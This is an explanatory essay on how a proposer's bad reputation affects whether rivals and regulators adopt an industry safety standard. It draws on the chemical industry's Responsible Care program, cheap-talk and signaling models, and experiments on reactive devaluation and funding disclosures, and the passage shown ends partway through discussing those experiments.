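# When a distrusted company proposes an industry-wide safety standard

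## What a shared safety standard is and how one gets adopted

A collective standard is a rule of conduct or design for most or all of the firms in an industry. Some are laws, and others rest on agreement, usually through a trade association. Such agreement is called industry self-regulation, which *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) defines as a voluntary association of firms to control their collective action.

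The proposer of such a rule is the firm, agency or association that first puts it forward. The rule's adopters are the rival firms, standards bodies, regulators and legislatures that must accept it before it takes effect. Adopters usually know who proposed the rule as well as what it says. The proposer's reputation is what they believe about its honesty, motives and competence, given its past conduct. If that reputation is bad, the proposal might lose support that the same words would have won coming from someone else. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, faced this problem when they proposed shared safety commitments to one another in 2026. Chemical manufacturers faced it decades earlier, and researchers have measured what happened to them unusually well.

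### Why competitors want a common rule

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. According to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Warren Anderson, then Union Carbide's chairman, called it "an industry issue" and not a Carbide one. He had an obvious motive to spread the blame, but other companies agreed with him. A Dow vice president recalled learning that a company could have the best performance in the world and still suffer from somebody else's accident. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

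In the early 1980s, Dow's Canadian company made a rough comparison of public opinion at different distances from its plants. People within about six kilometers had views about Dow in particular, while people farther away judged it by what they thought of chemical companies in general, according to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004). Scholars call this kind of shared reputation a reputation commons, meaning a good name that all the firms in an industry share and any one of them can damage.

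A careful firm could spend more on safety by itself, but that wouldn't protect it from the effects of a careless competitor's accident, and rivals with lower costs could undercut it. In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram say firms hesitate to go first partly because they put themselves at a disadvantage if nobody follows. A common rule solves both problems in principle, because everyone pays. But firms that never signed, or that signed and did nothing, also benefit from the industry's better image, and antitrust law limits how far competitors may go in punishing them.

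The chemical industry's shared standard was Responsible Care, which began in Canada. The US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, launched its version in 1988 according to the council's *Responsible Care overview*, though scholars usually give 1989. The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as community outreach, process safety and pollution prevention. Every member of the association had to adopt it.

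But the codes were loose. They required companies to run a waste reduction program without specifying how much waste to cut, so, as King and Lenox point out, using less office paper could in principle count. Members graded themselves once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the program's first decade.

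### What the program changed

In 2008 Barnett and King tested whether the shared fate that executives described was real, and whether Responsible Care did anything about it. They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 for accidents at chemical plants and refineries, and kept 92 in which somebody was hurt or killed and no other company news muddied the picture. They left out Bhopal itself as too extreme. Then they looked at the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations, excluding in each case the firm that had the accident. For each firm they computed an abnormal return, which is the part of a day's return that the market as a whole does not account for:

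$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (a_i + b_i R_{mt})$$

Here $R_{it}$ is firm $i$'s return on day $t$, $R_{mt}$ is the market's return, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ come from the firm's record over the 254 days before the accident. The sum of the abnormal returns through the fifth day measures the harm one firm's accident did to another firm's owners.

| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same industry |
| --- | --- |
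| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care (1990–2000) | negligible |

The firms that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the two decades. So in the late 1980s, a competitor's accident cost a chemical company roughly as much as an accident of its own.

The improvement came from accidents at the association's member firms. Before the program, these accidents hurt other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than accidents elsewhere did. Afterward that extra damage disappeared. Members, however, got no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did. They stayed even though they were paying for a benefit the whole industry shared, a situation in which one would expect firms to stop paying.

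The direction of the change seems more trustworthy than its exact size. Only about 4% of the study's observations date from before Bhopal and about 17% from between Bhopal and the program, so the first two rows of the table rest on few accidents. Many other things also changed after 1989. Barnett and King did check whether the memory of Bhopal was simply fading, and found that time since the disaster added no significant explanatory power.

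Investors worried less, but whether the plants got cleaner is a separate question. King and Lenox had already studied it using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that plants must report. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

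Members improved more slowly than non-members. When the two researchers switched to a model that compares each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because so few firms joined or left during the period. They therefore urged caution about claiming that the program did harm, but were more confident that it had not sped up members' improvement. They also found that firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong. Over the same period, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

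Because firms choose whether to join, simply comparing members with non-members can mislead. The program looks worse than it is if firms join because they are struggling to cut pollution, and better if they join when they were going to clean up anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by predicting a plant's membership from the circumstances of its owner's other plants, which should affect the decision to join but not the plant's own pollution. Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution relative to comparable non-members. In several specifications, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for plant size, rose by 7–9% relative to the comparison group, enough to offset about a year of the general decline.

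The industry replied, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had since replaced the old codes and added a security program with third-party verification. Its point about timing is fair, because neither pollution study covers the version of the program with third-party audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 member facilities under such audits.

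### Serving members' interests and being right

Responsible Care in its first decade was thus a success by one measure and a disappointment by another. Bowen (2017), in *Marking Their Own Homework*, borrows two useful terms for this from the sociologist Mark Suchman. A scheme has pragmatic legitimacy when the people closest to it calculate that it serves their interests, and moral legitimacy when people judge that it is the right thing to do. The fall in spillover harm gave chemical companies a good pragmatic reason to support Responsible Care, but it gave people living next to a plant no reason to think the air was cleaner.

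A scheme's moral legitimacy can rest on its consequences, its procedures or its structure, and it may do well on one but badly on another. On consequences, the pollution studies count against the early program. On procedure, Bowen cites a favorable 1995 assessment of the Australian version's codes and community engagement. Structure concerns whether the scheme looks like the right organization for the job. Who proposed the scheme probably matters most directly here, since a company with a poor safety record doesn't look like the right one to write a safety rule, even if the rule is good.

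Different adopters need different amounts of each kind of legitimacy. A rival firm can sign simply because it benefits from signing. A regulator or legislator has to defend the decision to people who get nothing from it, and the industry's approval is a weak defense. Bowen also notes that the two kinds of legitimacy can conflict, because the flexibility that attracts firms to a scheme can also undermine its results. Responsible Care's codes, which set no required level of waste reduction, are a good example.

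### From draft to compliance

Moffet and colleagues' detailed history of the program in Canada shows the stages a proposal goes through. The program started in 1979 as a one-page statement of good intentions from the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association. When the association later expanded the page into six codes, it took the drafts to a panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labor advocates, and each code went through six or seven rounds on average. At the drafting stage, a proposer's reputation has little effect on the wording, but the choice of co-authors affects how others will read it.

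The proposal then needs sponsors. In 1983 a dozen member companies publicly signed the statement. Early signatures matter because other companies use them to judge whether a proposal is one company's project or something broader. In the United States, the promoters included Union Carbide, the company behind the Bhopal disaster. Robert Kennedy, who ran Union Carbide after the disaster, helped get Responsible Care onto the US association's agenda, according to the Science History Institute, which holds his oral history. Union Carbide's involvement evidently did not stop the idea. But the proposal went out under the association's name, so we can't tell from this case how a "Union Carbide safety code" would have fared.

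The remaining rivals then have to decide whether to adopt the standard. Several Canadian companies balked, in part because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement as the test of due diligence after an accident. That worry would apply no matter who proposed the statement, but in other industries companies have objected because they distrusted the proposer. After a sweatshop scandal in El Monte in 1995, some California clothing companies tried to recruit their main competitors into an anti-sweatshop alliance. Yue and Ingram recount that the effort failed because the competitors suspected "backroom competition". In such cases, competitors fear that the proposer is raising rivals' costs, that is, backing a rule that burdens them more than it burdens the proposer.

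Public authorities come into it even when a standard is voluntary. The Canadian association twice asked the Competition Bureau for an opinion on the program and got a favorable answer both times. Environmental regulators faced a harder choice: should a company's membership move it down the list for inspections? Here a name can stand in for checking. Industry and government officials agreed that the program had built trust between them, while environmental advocates objected to relying on it, and had a good example to hand. In 1995 Tioxide, a member at the time, received the largest penalty that Canada had ever imposed under federal environmental law. (A standard that is to become a statute needs a legislature as well, which Responsible Care never did.)

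In the last stage, compliance, outsiders must again decide whether to believe the proposer, this time about results. The US association made that difficult. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, it set no deadline at first, and only a hired consultant knew how each member was doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of laggards to one of its committees. In 2000 it decided to rank members on parts of the codes but show the ranking only to members. The Canadian association had introduced external verification in 1994, so outsiders had to rely less on the association's word.

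### When a reputation sinks a proposal

Proposals fail all the time, and distrusted companies make some of them, so a failure under a bad name proves little. The claim that a reputation *sinks* a standard needs a counterfactual: adopters rejected the text, and they would have adopted the same text from another proposer. Write $A(x, i, t, p) = 1$ if adopters with interests $i$ accept text $x$ at time $t$ from proposer $p$, and $0$ if they refuse. The reputation of $p$ sank the proposal if

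$$A(x, i, t, p) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad A(x, i, t, q) = 1$$

for some other realistic proposer $q$. Nobody observes both outcomes in a real case, so the evidence has to come from experiments that vary the name, or from texts that come back later under a different one. The definition is also deliberately narrow. A bad name that delays a standard by two years, or forces concessions, has done damage without sinking anything.

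Four explanations compete in any given case:

- The text has faults. It may be vague, unenforceable or aimed at the wrong hazard, and then it deserves to fail whoever wrote it. A good sign of this is that adopters ask for specific changes and sign once they get them.
- Adopters have interests of their own. A sound rule can still cost a particular firm more than it brings in, or expose it to lawsuits, as the Canadian lawyers feared.
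- The timing is wrong. Before a disaster there may be no pressure to act, and an election or a recession can push a proposal off the agenda.
- Adopters distrust the proposer. Only this explanation predicts that the same text would pass under another name with everything else unchanged.

The first and last of these are easy to confuse. An adopter who can't evaluate a technical text may use its author's identity to judge what might be hidden in it, and then sincerely describe the objection as a doubt about the text. The objection counts as reputation if the same text from a trusted author would not have raised that doubt.

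The explanations can also work together, as they did with the Canadian statement. In 1983 it had a dozen signatures, and several companies were refusing to sign. In 1984, after Bhopal and a poll that revealed wide public distrust of the industry, the association made commitment to the statement a condition of membership. The proposer was the same, and its industry's public standing was, if anything, worse, but the timing had changed, and with it the members' view of what their own interests required. The association's poor credibility therefore did not cause the slow start, though an observer writing in 1983 could easily have thought it did.

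## How adopters infer a motive from a proposal

Economists and political scientists have worked out what a careful listener should conclude from a speaker who has something to gain. Discounting what such a speaker says is often rational, but how much to discount it depends on what the listener thinks the speaker is trying to do.

### Talk between parties who want different things

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. A sender has information that a receiver lacks and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk if sending it, whether true or false, has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. The receiver knows that the sender may shade the message and allows for it. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and communication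 is more informative when their preferences are more alike.

Suppose the danger from a product lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants. A company knows the danger but wants a rule that is 0.1 stricter. If the regulator believed the company's figure, the company would add 0.1 to it, and if the regulator then subtracted 0.1, the company would add more. The regulator therefore can't rely on a precise figure, but the company can still credibly report "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. The regulator responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the company would like a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 it prefers the 0.15 rule and above 0.3 it prefers the 0.65 rule, so it has no reason to misreport. If the company wanted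 a rule at least 0.25 stricter than the danger warrants, even a report of "low" or "high" would not be credible, and the regulator would learn nothing.

A company that proposes a standard may want others to adopt it whatever the facts are. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2024 lecture on cheap talk gives the example of a sender who always wants the receiver to choose one particular action. No message from such a sender can be informative.

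*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) describes a laboratory test in which people were somewhat more honest than the model predicts. Senders' messages revealed less of the truth when the two sides' preferences diverged, as expected, but still more than the model predicts. So an adopter who ignores everything said by a company with a stake in the outcome is probably missing useful information.

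Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins studied a listener with a simpler choice in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). A voter has to pick one of two options, and a speaker, who may lie, says whether one is better or worse than the other. The voter is unsure of the speaker's interests and knowledge. As Lupia (2004) summarizes the model, persuasion requires the voter to *perceive* common interests and to perceive that the speaker knows the subject, but it does not require the speaker to have good character. A company with a bad history could therefore persuade a regulator who sees that they want the same thing on this one question. An honest company could fail because nobody believes that its interests are shared.

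Lupia names three outside forces that can substitute for these perceptions: verification, penalties for lying, and effort that the listener can observe. Jurors, for example, believe witnesses they have never met partly because lawyers cross-examine the witnesses and perjury is a crime.

### Low trust and suspected hostility

These models imply two reactions to a distrusted proposer, which are easy to confuse without numbers. The numbers below are hypothetical.

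An adopter is considering a standard it can't evaluate. Half of all possible standards are good. Adopting any standard reduces the adopter's payoff by 4, but a good one also adds 10, while a bad one adds nothing. If $q$ is the probability that this standard is good, adopting it gains $10q - 4$ on average, so the adopter should accept whenever $q$ is above 0.4. An anonymous standard picked at random has $q = 0.5$, so the adopter should accept it.

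Now suppose a company puts its name on the text. With probability $t$ the company is honest, which here means that it proposes every good standard and no bad ones. Otherwise it is dishonest: it proposes every bad standard, and proposes good ones with probability $s$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$q = \frac{t + (1-t)s}{t + (1-t)s + (1-t)}$$

Suppose the adopter thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the company is honest. If a dishonest company would propose any standard ($s = 1$), a good standard arises and gets proposed with probability 0.5, and a bad one with probability 0.4. The probability that a proposed standard is good is then $q = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56$, so the adopter accepts even though it thinks the company is probably dishonest.

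The result changes if a dishonest company would propose good standards only a quarter of the time ($s = 0.25$). The probability of a good proposal drops to 0.2 while the probability of a bad one stays at 0.4, so $q = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33$, and the adopter refuses a text it would have accepted if the proposal had been anonymous.

| Probability that the company is honest | $q$ if a dishonest company proposes everything | $q$ if it holds back most good standards |
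| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

In the middle column, even a complete loss of trust leaves $q$ at 0.5. Low trust alone makes the recommendation uninformative, so the adopter judges the standard as it would an anonymous text. In the right-hand column, the proposal itself is evidence against the standard, because the adopter suspects that the company chose it because it is bad. This difference hardly matters for a highly trusted company.

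With hostile selection, knowing the proposer's name makes the adopter rate the text lower than an anonymous one whenever $t$ is below about 0.43, but the adopter still accepts it unless $t$ is below about 0.29.

Losing the recommendation can still lead an adopter to reject an expensive standard. If adoption cost 6 instead of 4, the adopter would need $q$ above 0.6. It would reject an anonymous text and one from the company with $t = 0.2$, even if that company proposed everything, but it would accept the same text from a company with $t = 0.9$. So a proposal can fail because of its proposer's reputation even if the adopter doesn't suspect hostility, but a name is worse than no name only if the adopter does.

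### Why a company might prefer a bad standard

Adopters have some reason to suspect hostile selection, because a company can gain from rules that are bad for everyone else. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how. It compares raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, a long-standing concern in antitrust law, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable even if no competitor leaves the market, because firms with higher costs cut their output right away and the large firm can then raise its price or its market share. It also requires no initial losses or large financial reserves. One method is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it.

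The large firm's own costs may rise as well. The strategy is profitable if, at the firm's original output,

$$\Delta p > \Delta AC$$

where $\Delta p$ is the increase in the price it can charge and $\Delta AC$ is the increase in its own average cost. The price increase depends on how much the rule raises the smaller competitors' marginal costs (the cost of making one more unit) and on how readily customers buy less when prices go up. If customers are very sensitive to price, the strategy doesn't work. One of the examples in the paper is an industry-wide wage contract, which raised costs more for small firms that relied heavily on labor than for large firms that relied on machinery. The early theory was mostly about such variable costs, and Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, extended it to costs that don't depend on output. A required annual audit would be one, and it weighs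 more on a small firm because the firm has fewer sales to spread it over.

Critics often add the related charge of regulatory capture, which means that regulation has been bent to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. But a rule that raises rivals' costs can still be good for the public, and then it isn't capture. Capture can also happen without hurting any existing firm. Salop and Scheffman point out that a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can raise the whole industry's profits if newcomers can't easily enter, customers have few alternatives, and the rule adds more to marginal costs than to average costs. Agreement among competitors is therefore weak evidence that a standard serves the public.

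The best evidence on how often firms back regulation for this reason comes from climate policy. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), Kennard modeled two competitors that make campaign contributions to a policymaker, who then decides how strict a rule to set. Regulation raises both firms' costs but also shifts sales toward the firm that can adapt more cheaply. In the model, a firm gains from a stricter rule only if its cost of adapting is less than half its competitor's. With a smaller advantage, its higher costs outweigh the extra sales.

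A company needs an even greater capacity to adapt before it wants regulation if it has foreign competitors that the rule doesn't cover. By Kennard's formula, a company with two domestic competitors and no foreign ones needs about 1.5 times their average capacity. With three foreign competitors as well, it needs 3 times that average. Adopters can use this as a rough test of motive. A company that asks for a national rule that doesn't cover its foreign rivals is less likely to be doing so just to burden its competitors at home.

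Kennard then looked at the cap-and-trade bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2009, which would have put a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The aluminum producer Alcoa was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70% of its smelting operations. Its competitor Noranda, whose only US smelter bought power from a utility that ran almost entirely on coal, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

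Publicly traded US firms were more likely to lobby for the bill if their competitors were concentrated in places with high expected costs. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' expected costs was associated with an increase of around 70% in the probability of support, relative to the base rate. The emissions of the electricity supply in a firm's own location made little difference. This fits the theory well, since relative cost is what should matter. But the result is a correlation, and it doesn't show what any particular company's executives had in mind. Missing data also cut the list of 8,216 firms to 2,722 in one analysis and 531 in the other.

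A company may not know at first how a rule will affect it. The electric utility Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado voters approved in 2004. It then found that the rule burdened its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, far more than it burdened Xcel. In 2007 it joined the successful campaign for a stricter standard. Xcel was presumably sincere in 2004, but an adopter who took its opposition as a sign that the rule would hurt Xcel would have been wrong.

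### What a good record proves

When a company's motives are hard to see, its past conduct is the obvious substitute. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), a listener must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain, and only actions can show reliability. A speaker becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when a speaker benefits from exploiting that credibility.

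In the illustration above, suppose the company with a 0.2 chance of being honest had earlier proposed a standard that turned out to be good. A dishonest company that holds back most good standards would have been unlikely to propose it, so the adopter should raise its estimate of the company's honesty from 0.2 to 0.5. This one success raises $q$ for the next proposal from 0.33 to 0.56, which is enough for it to pass.

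But a dishonest company can anticipate this and propose a good standard first to get the next one through. An adopter who expects this should raise its estimate by less. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who apply such models to secret intelligence sources, note that in equilibrium a period of building trust typically comes before exploitation. A good record is probably most informative if the company built it when it had about as much to gain from cheating as it does now. Years of accurate reporting on minor matters give adopters little reason to trust a proposal that could decide who leads the industry.

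Even honest companies sometimes propose bad standards by mistake, so one bad proposal doesn't prove a company dishonest, as it does in the simple version of the illustration. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to speakers whose own information is unreliable, such as financial commentators with inside knowledge. Because an honest commentator is also wrong sometimes, an opportunist can mislead the market repeatedly without the public ever being certain of it. Safety standards involve at least as much honest uncertainty, so adopters can attribute a company's mixed record to either honest error or opportunism.

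### Outside checks and costly signals

An adopter can also stop trying to judge the company and have someone examine the standard. Suppose an outside reviewer in the illustration catches 80% of bad standards and passes all good ones. The bad proposals that get through shrink from 0.4 to 0.08, and for a text that passes,

$$q = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.08} = 0.71$$

The adopter still assigns a prior probability of only 0.2 to the company being honest, and still suspects hostile selection, but it should now accept. Even a weak check would be enough, because catching more than 25% of bad standards would raise $q$ above 0.4.

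The reviewer might be biased too. If there were a 50% chance that the reviewer would approve anything the company proposed, $q$ would be 0.45, which is still high enough for the review to help. The review would stop helping only if the adopter thought this was more than about 69% likely. These figures assume that the company can't tailor a bad standard to get past the reviewer, which is optimistic if the company knows the subject better than anyone else.

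Seeking a review doesn't prove good intentions either. Li (2010), in *Peddling Influence through Intermediaries*, modeled senders who can speak directly or through a go-between, where both the sender and the go-between may be biased. Biased senders use a go-between less often than objective senders when they care little about their reputation, but more often when they care a great deal. A company with a reputation to repair therefore has a good reason to seek outside endorsement whether or not its proposal is sound. In Li's model, a biased sender and a biased go-between also tend to tell the truth together or distort it together, so an endorsement may be least reliable when the proposal is also least reliable.

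Penalties work differently, by giving proposers something to lose if they lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* starts from two older traditions, one in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie, and another in which they can lie without penalty. Most real proposers are somewhere in between. A company can exaggerate in a press release at little risk, but a false claim in sworn testimony can lead to prosecution, so the same claim about a safety measure's cost should carry more weight in testimony.

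A costly signal relies on the proposer's own choice to bear a cost. It is an act that adopters believe because a proposer with bad motives would find it too expensive. If $g$ is what a proposer gains by convincing the adopter, and $c$ is what the act costs it, then a signal that separates honest proposers from dishonest ones requires

$$c_{\text{honest}} < g_{\text{honest}} \quad \text{and} \quad c_{\text{dishonest}} > g_{\text{dishonest}}$$

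An expensive advertising campaign costs an honest company and a dishonest one about the same, so its expense helps adopters tell them apart only if the dishonest company has less to gain from advertising.

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, applied this idea to firms that go beyond what the law requires. Two firms can use either a dirty technology or a clean one that may cost more, and the first firm is better at using the clean one. Both firms know what the clean technology costs, but the government doesn't. The government would like to require it if it is cheap but not if it is expensive, and starts out too pessimistic about the cost to act. The first firm gains from the requirement whatever the technology costs, because its competitor suffers more. It would therefore say the technology is cheap whether or not that was true. The competitor's claim that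 it is expensive isn't credible either, so the government should discount what both firms say.

The first firm can adopt the clean technology before anyone requires it. In Denicolò's numerical example, this costs nothing if the technology is cheap. If it is expensive, his formulas imply that early adoption costs the firm about 44% of its profit in the first period, while regulation would later raise its profit by about 27% and cut its competitor's by 86%. A firm whose technology is expensive therefore loses money by bluffing, unless the period under regulation counts for more than about 1.65 times as much as the period before. Below that point, early adoption is a perfectly accurate signal that the technology is cheap, and the government regulates exactly when it should.

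The longer a company expects to profit from a rule, the more it can afford to spend on looking sincere. Past a certain point, a firm that knows the technology is expensive will sometimes bluff, and the government will sometimes impose a rule that does more harm than good. This makes costly signals less reliable for important rules, which tend to last.

Denicolò's main real case is gasoline in California. The oil company Arco had developed a cleaner fuel in the 1980s and asked the state's air regulator to use it as the basis for its 1996 standards. The industry's trade association strongly opposed the new rules, which its members expected to raise refining costs substantially. The regulator went ahead, and the industry became more concentrated afterward, which suggests that Arco may have gained at its competitors' expense. (He reads DuPont's support for limits on ozone-depleting chemicals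 in the same way.)

Arco's fuel was evidence that compliance was feasible, but it revealed little about Arco's motives. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* says that companies normally raise rivals' costs through the state, and that voluntarily raising their own costs makes little sense as part of that strategy. But in Denicolò's model, it can be a first step toward getting the state involved. So when a company follows its own proposed standard before anyone else has to, adopters can conclude that the standard is probably workable, but they can't rule out that the company expects to profit from their compliance.

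### When a self-interested proposal is good for everyone

One objection to this suspicion is that a company can profit from a standard that is also right. In Denicolò's example of an accurate signal, the first firm wants to hurt its competitor and the government knows this, but regulating is still correct because the benefit of removing the pollution exceeds the cost.

Salop and Scheffman likewise treat the firm's profit, the injury to its rivals and the loss to consumers as conditions to check separately. They do find that a strategy that raises costs and prices without making the product more attractive reduces the combined welfare of consumers and firms. But that calculation leaves out third parties, such as the neighbors of a chemical plant, whom safety standards are often meant to protect.

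In the illustration, the company's profit doesn't appear in $10q - 4$, so it matters only if it affects which standards the company proposes. A company that would gain equally from good and bad standards has as much reason to propose the good ones as the bad ones, so its proposals are no worse than anonymous texts. Adopters therefore need to know whether the company would gain *more* from a bad standard than from a good one. Alcoa's hydroelectric power would have given it an advantage under a well-designed emissions limit and probably under many badly designed ones too, so that advantage was a poor guide to the quality of the bill. A narrower provision that only one company could meet would deserve much more suspicion.

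Adopters also have less reason to discount a standard because of its source as they learn more about the text. Someone who has studied a standard closely and is confident that it is good can infer little more from who wrote it. If that person still rates it lower because of its author, the models above don't justify this, and the more likely explanation is reactive devaluation, the tendency to rate a proposal lower because an opponent made it.

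## Experiments that change only the name on a proposal

No real dispute shows how adopters would have treated the same text under another name, so experimenters randomly divide people into groups and give each group the same text under a different name. Each person needs to rate only one version. Because the groups are alike on average, a large difference between their ratings probably comes from the name.

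The best designs also include a version of the proposal from a neutral source or with no source named. If people like a plan better when it comes from an ally than from an enemy, the ally's name might be raising support or the enemy's name might be lowering it. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by comparing only those two versions.

### Plans from an opponent

Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed the idea of reactive devaluation in 1988. In an early experiment, Stillinger and her co-authors asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear arms cuts by both superpowers. The researchers attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, to unnamed policy analysts or to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

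| Named source | Share who called the plan favorable to the US or even-handed |
| --- | --- |
| Reagan | 90% |
| Policy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

Reagan's name added 10 percentage points to the analysts' figure, while Gorbachev's subtracted 36. Some of that difference in size arises because Reagan's name could have added at most 20 points. But Gorbachev's name clearly hurt the plan, which did much worse under it than under a neutral one.

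The pedestrians may still have been rational, since Gorbachev knew more about the military balance than they did and had a reason to want a deal that favored his side. The question was also about who would benefit, not whether to accept the plan. Someone could think a plan slightly favored the Soviet Union and still want it because it made nuclear war less likely.

The researchers also studied a dispute at Stanford University over its investments in South Africa, which was then under apartheid. Students rated divestment plans before and after the university announced its own. They rated the plans, including the one the university eventually chose, more highly while these were still hypothetical. This is a weaker test of the effect of a proposer's name, because the difference was whether the university had actually put a plan forward, and other events on campus could have shifted opinion in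 the meantime. Still, it suggests that a company may find its rivals more enthusiastic about a hypothetical standard than about one it actually proposes.

*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses loss aversion as one possible cause. This tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains could make people dislike any compromise that requires them to give something up. It can't explain the arms survey results by itself, though, because the cuts were the same under all three names.

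*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same pattern in another conflict, using real peace plans. In the first of three studies, the researchers showed Israeli Jews a plan that Israel had written. Participants rated it less favorably if they thought it came from the Palestinians than if they thought it came from their own government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when told it came from the other side.

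The second study also found suspicion within one side. When the researchers credited a proposal to a dovish Israeli government, Arabs and Jewish "hawks", but not Jewish "doves", thought it would help the other side and be rather bad for their own. The hawks distrusted the government even though it was their own, which fits Lupia's point that persuasion depends on whether listeners *perceive* common interests. Members of a trade association could distrust a fellow member in the same way.

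The third study looked at whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. This possibility matters for safety standards, which often rely on words like "adequate" and "reasonable". An adopter might read "adequate safeguards" as sensible flexibility in one company's draft and as a loophole in an identically worded draft from another.

An opponent can also affect how people judge a proposal it didn't write. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read a news report that the other side had either accepted or rejected a concession Israel had proposed. The reported reaction influenced how they evaluated the concession. So a distrusted company might affect a standard's chances just by welcoming it.

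### Whether good evidence offsets a bad name

Physicians reading about drug trials are more like a regulator reading a company's safety proposal. In both cases, the company knows more than the reader and has money at stake, but the reader has the training to judge its methods.

*A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether that training keeps physicians from discounting a rigorous trial because of who funded it. The researchers approached 503 internists, and 269 responded. Each physician read summaries of three invented trials of made-up drugs, such as "lampytinib". The researchers gave each trial high, medium or low rigor by changing features such as sample size, blinding and the dropout rate. They also varied the disclosure, which named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes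 of Health (NIH) or didn't mention funding. According to NEJM Clinician, the industry disclosure also mentioned the lead author's financial ties, so the study can't separate the effect of those ties from the effect of industry funding.

According to MDedge, the physicians were 36% less likely to prescribe a drug from a low-rigor trial than one from a medium-rigor trial. They were also 32% less likely to prescribe a drug if the summary said a company had funded the trial than if it didn't mention funding. The industry label therefore reduced their willingness to prescribe almost as much as a drop from medium to low rigor did.

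That penalty was similar for high-rigor and low-rigor trials. Rigor helped a company's trial as it helped any other, but the company had to run a more rigorous trial than an anonymous sponsor to get the same response. Physicians were about half as willing to prescribe after an industry trial as after an NIH trial, which implies that the trusted NIH label raised their willingness by roughly a third compared with no label.

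Whether the physicians were right to react this way is disputed. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012), the researchers thought a trial's rigor should matter more to its credibility than its funding disclosure. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) took the physicians' side. A good argument for skepticism is that a summary can show that a trial was blinded but not what the company left out. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues point out in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) that internal documents made public through lawsuits show that drug companies have reported favorable results selectively. A safety standard can similarly be precise and enforceable but omit a hazard that only its proposer knows about.

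A more serious limitation is that the participants knew that the trials weren't real and that the study was about funding disclosure. That drew their attention to the label, and some of them may have given the answer they thought the researchers expected.

Researchers hid the purpose of two later experiments, and neither experiment found a significant effect. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues used 75 real summaries of industry-funded trials, all with conclusions favorable to the drug. They disguised the drugs and authors, translated the text into French and prepared three versions of each summary. One didn't mention funding, another named the company that paid for the trial, and the third also listed the authors' conflicts of interest. In one example of the third version, four of the seven authors worked for the company, Abbott, and the other three had financial or other ties to it.

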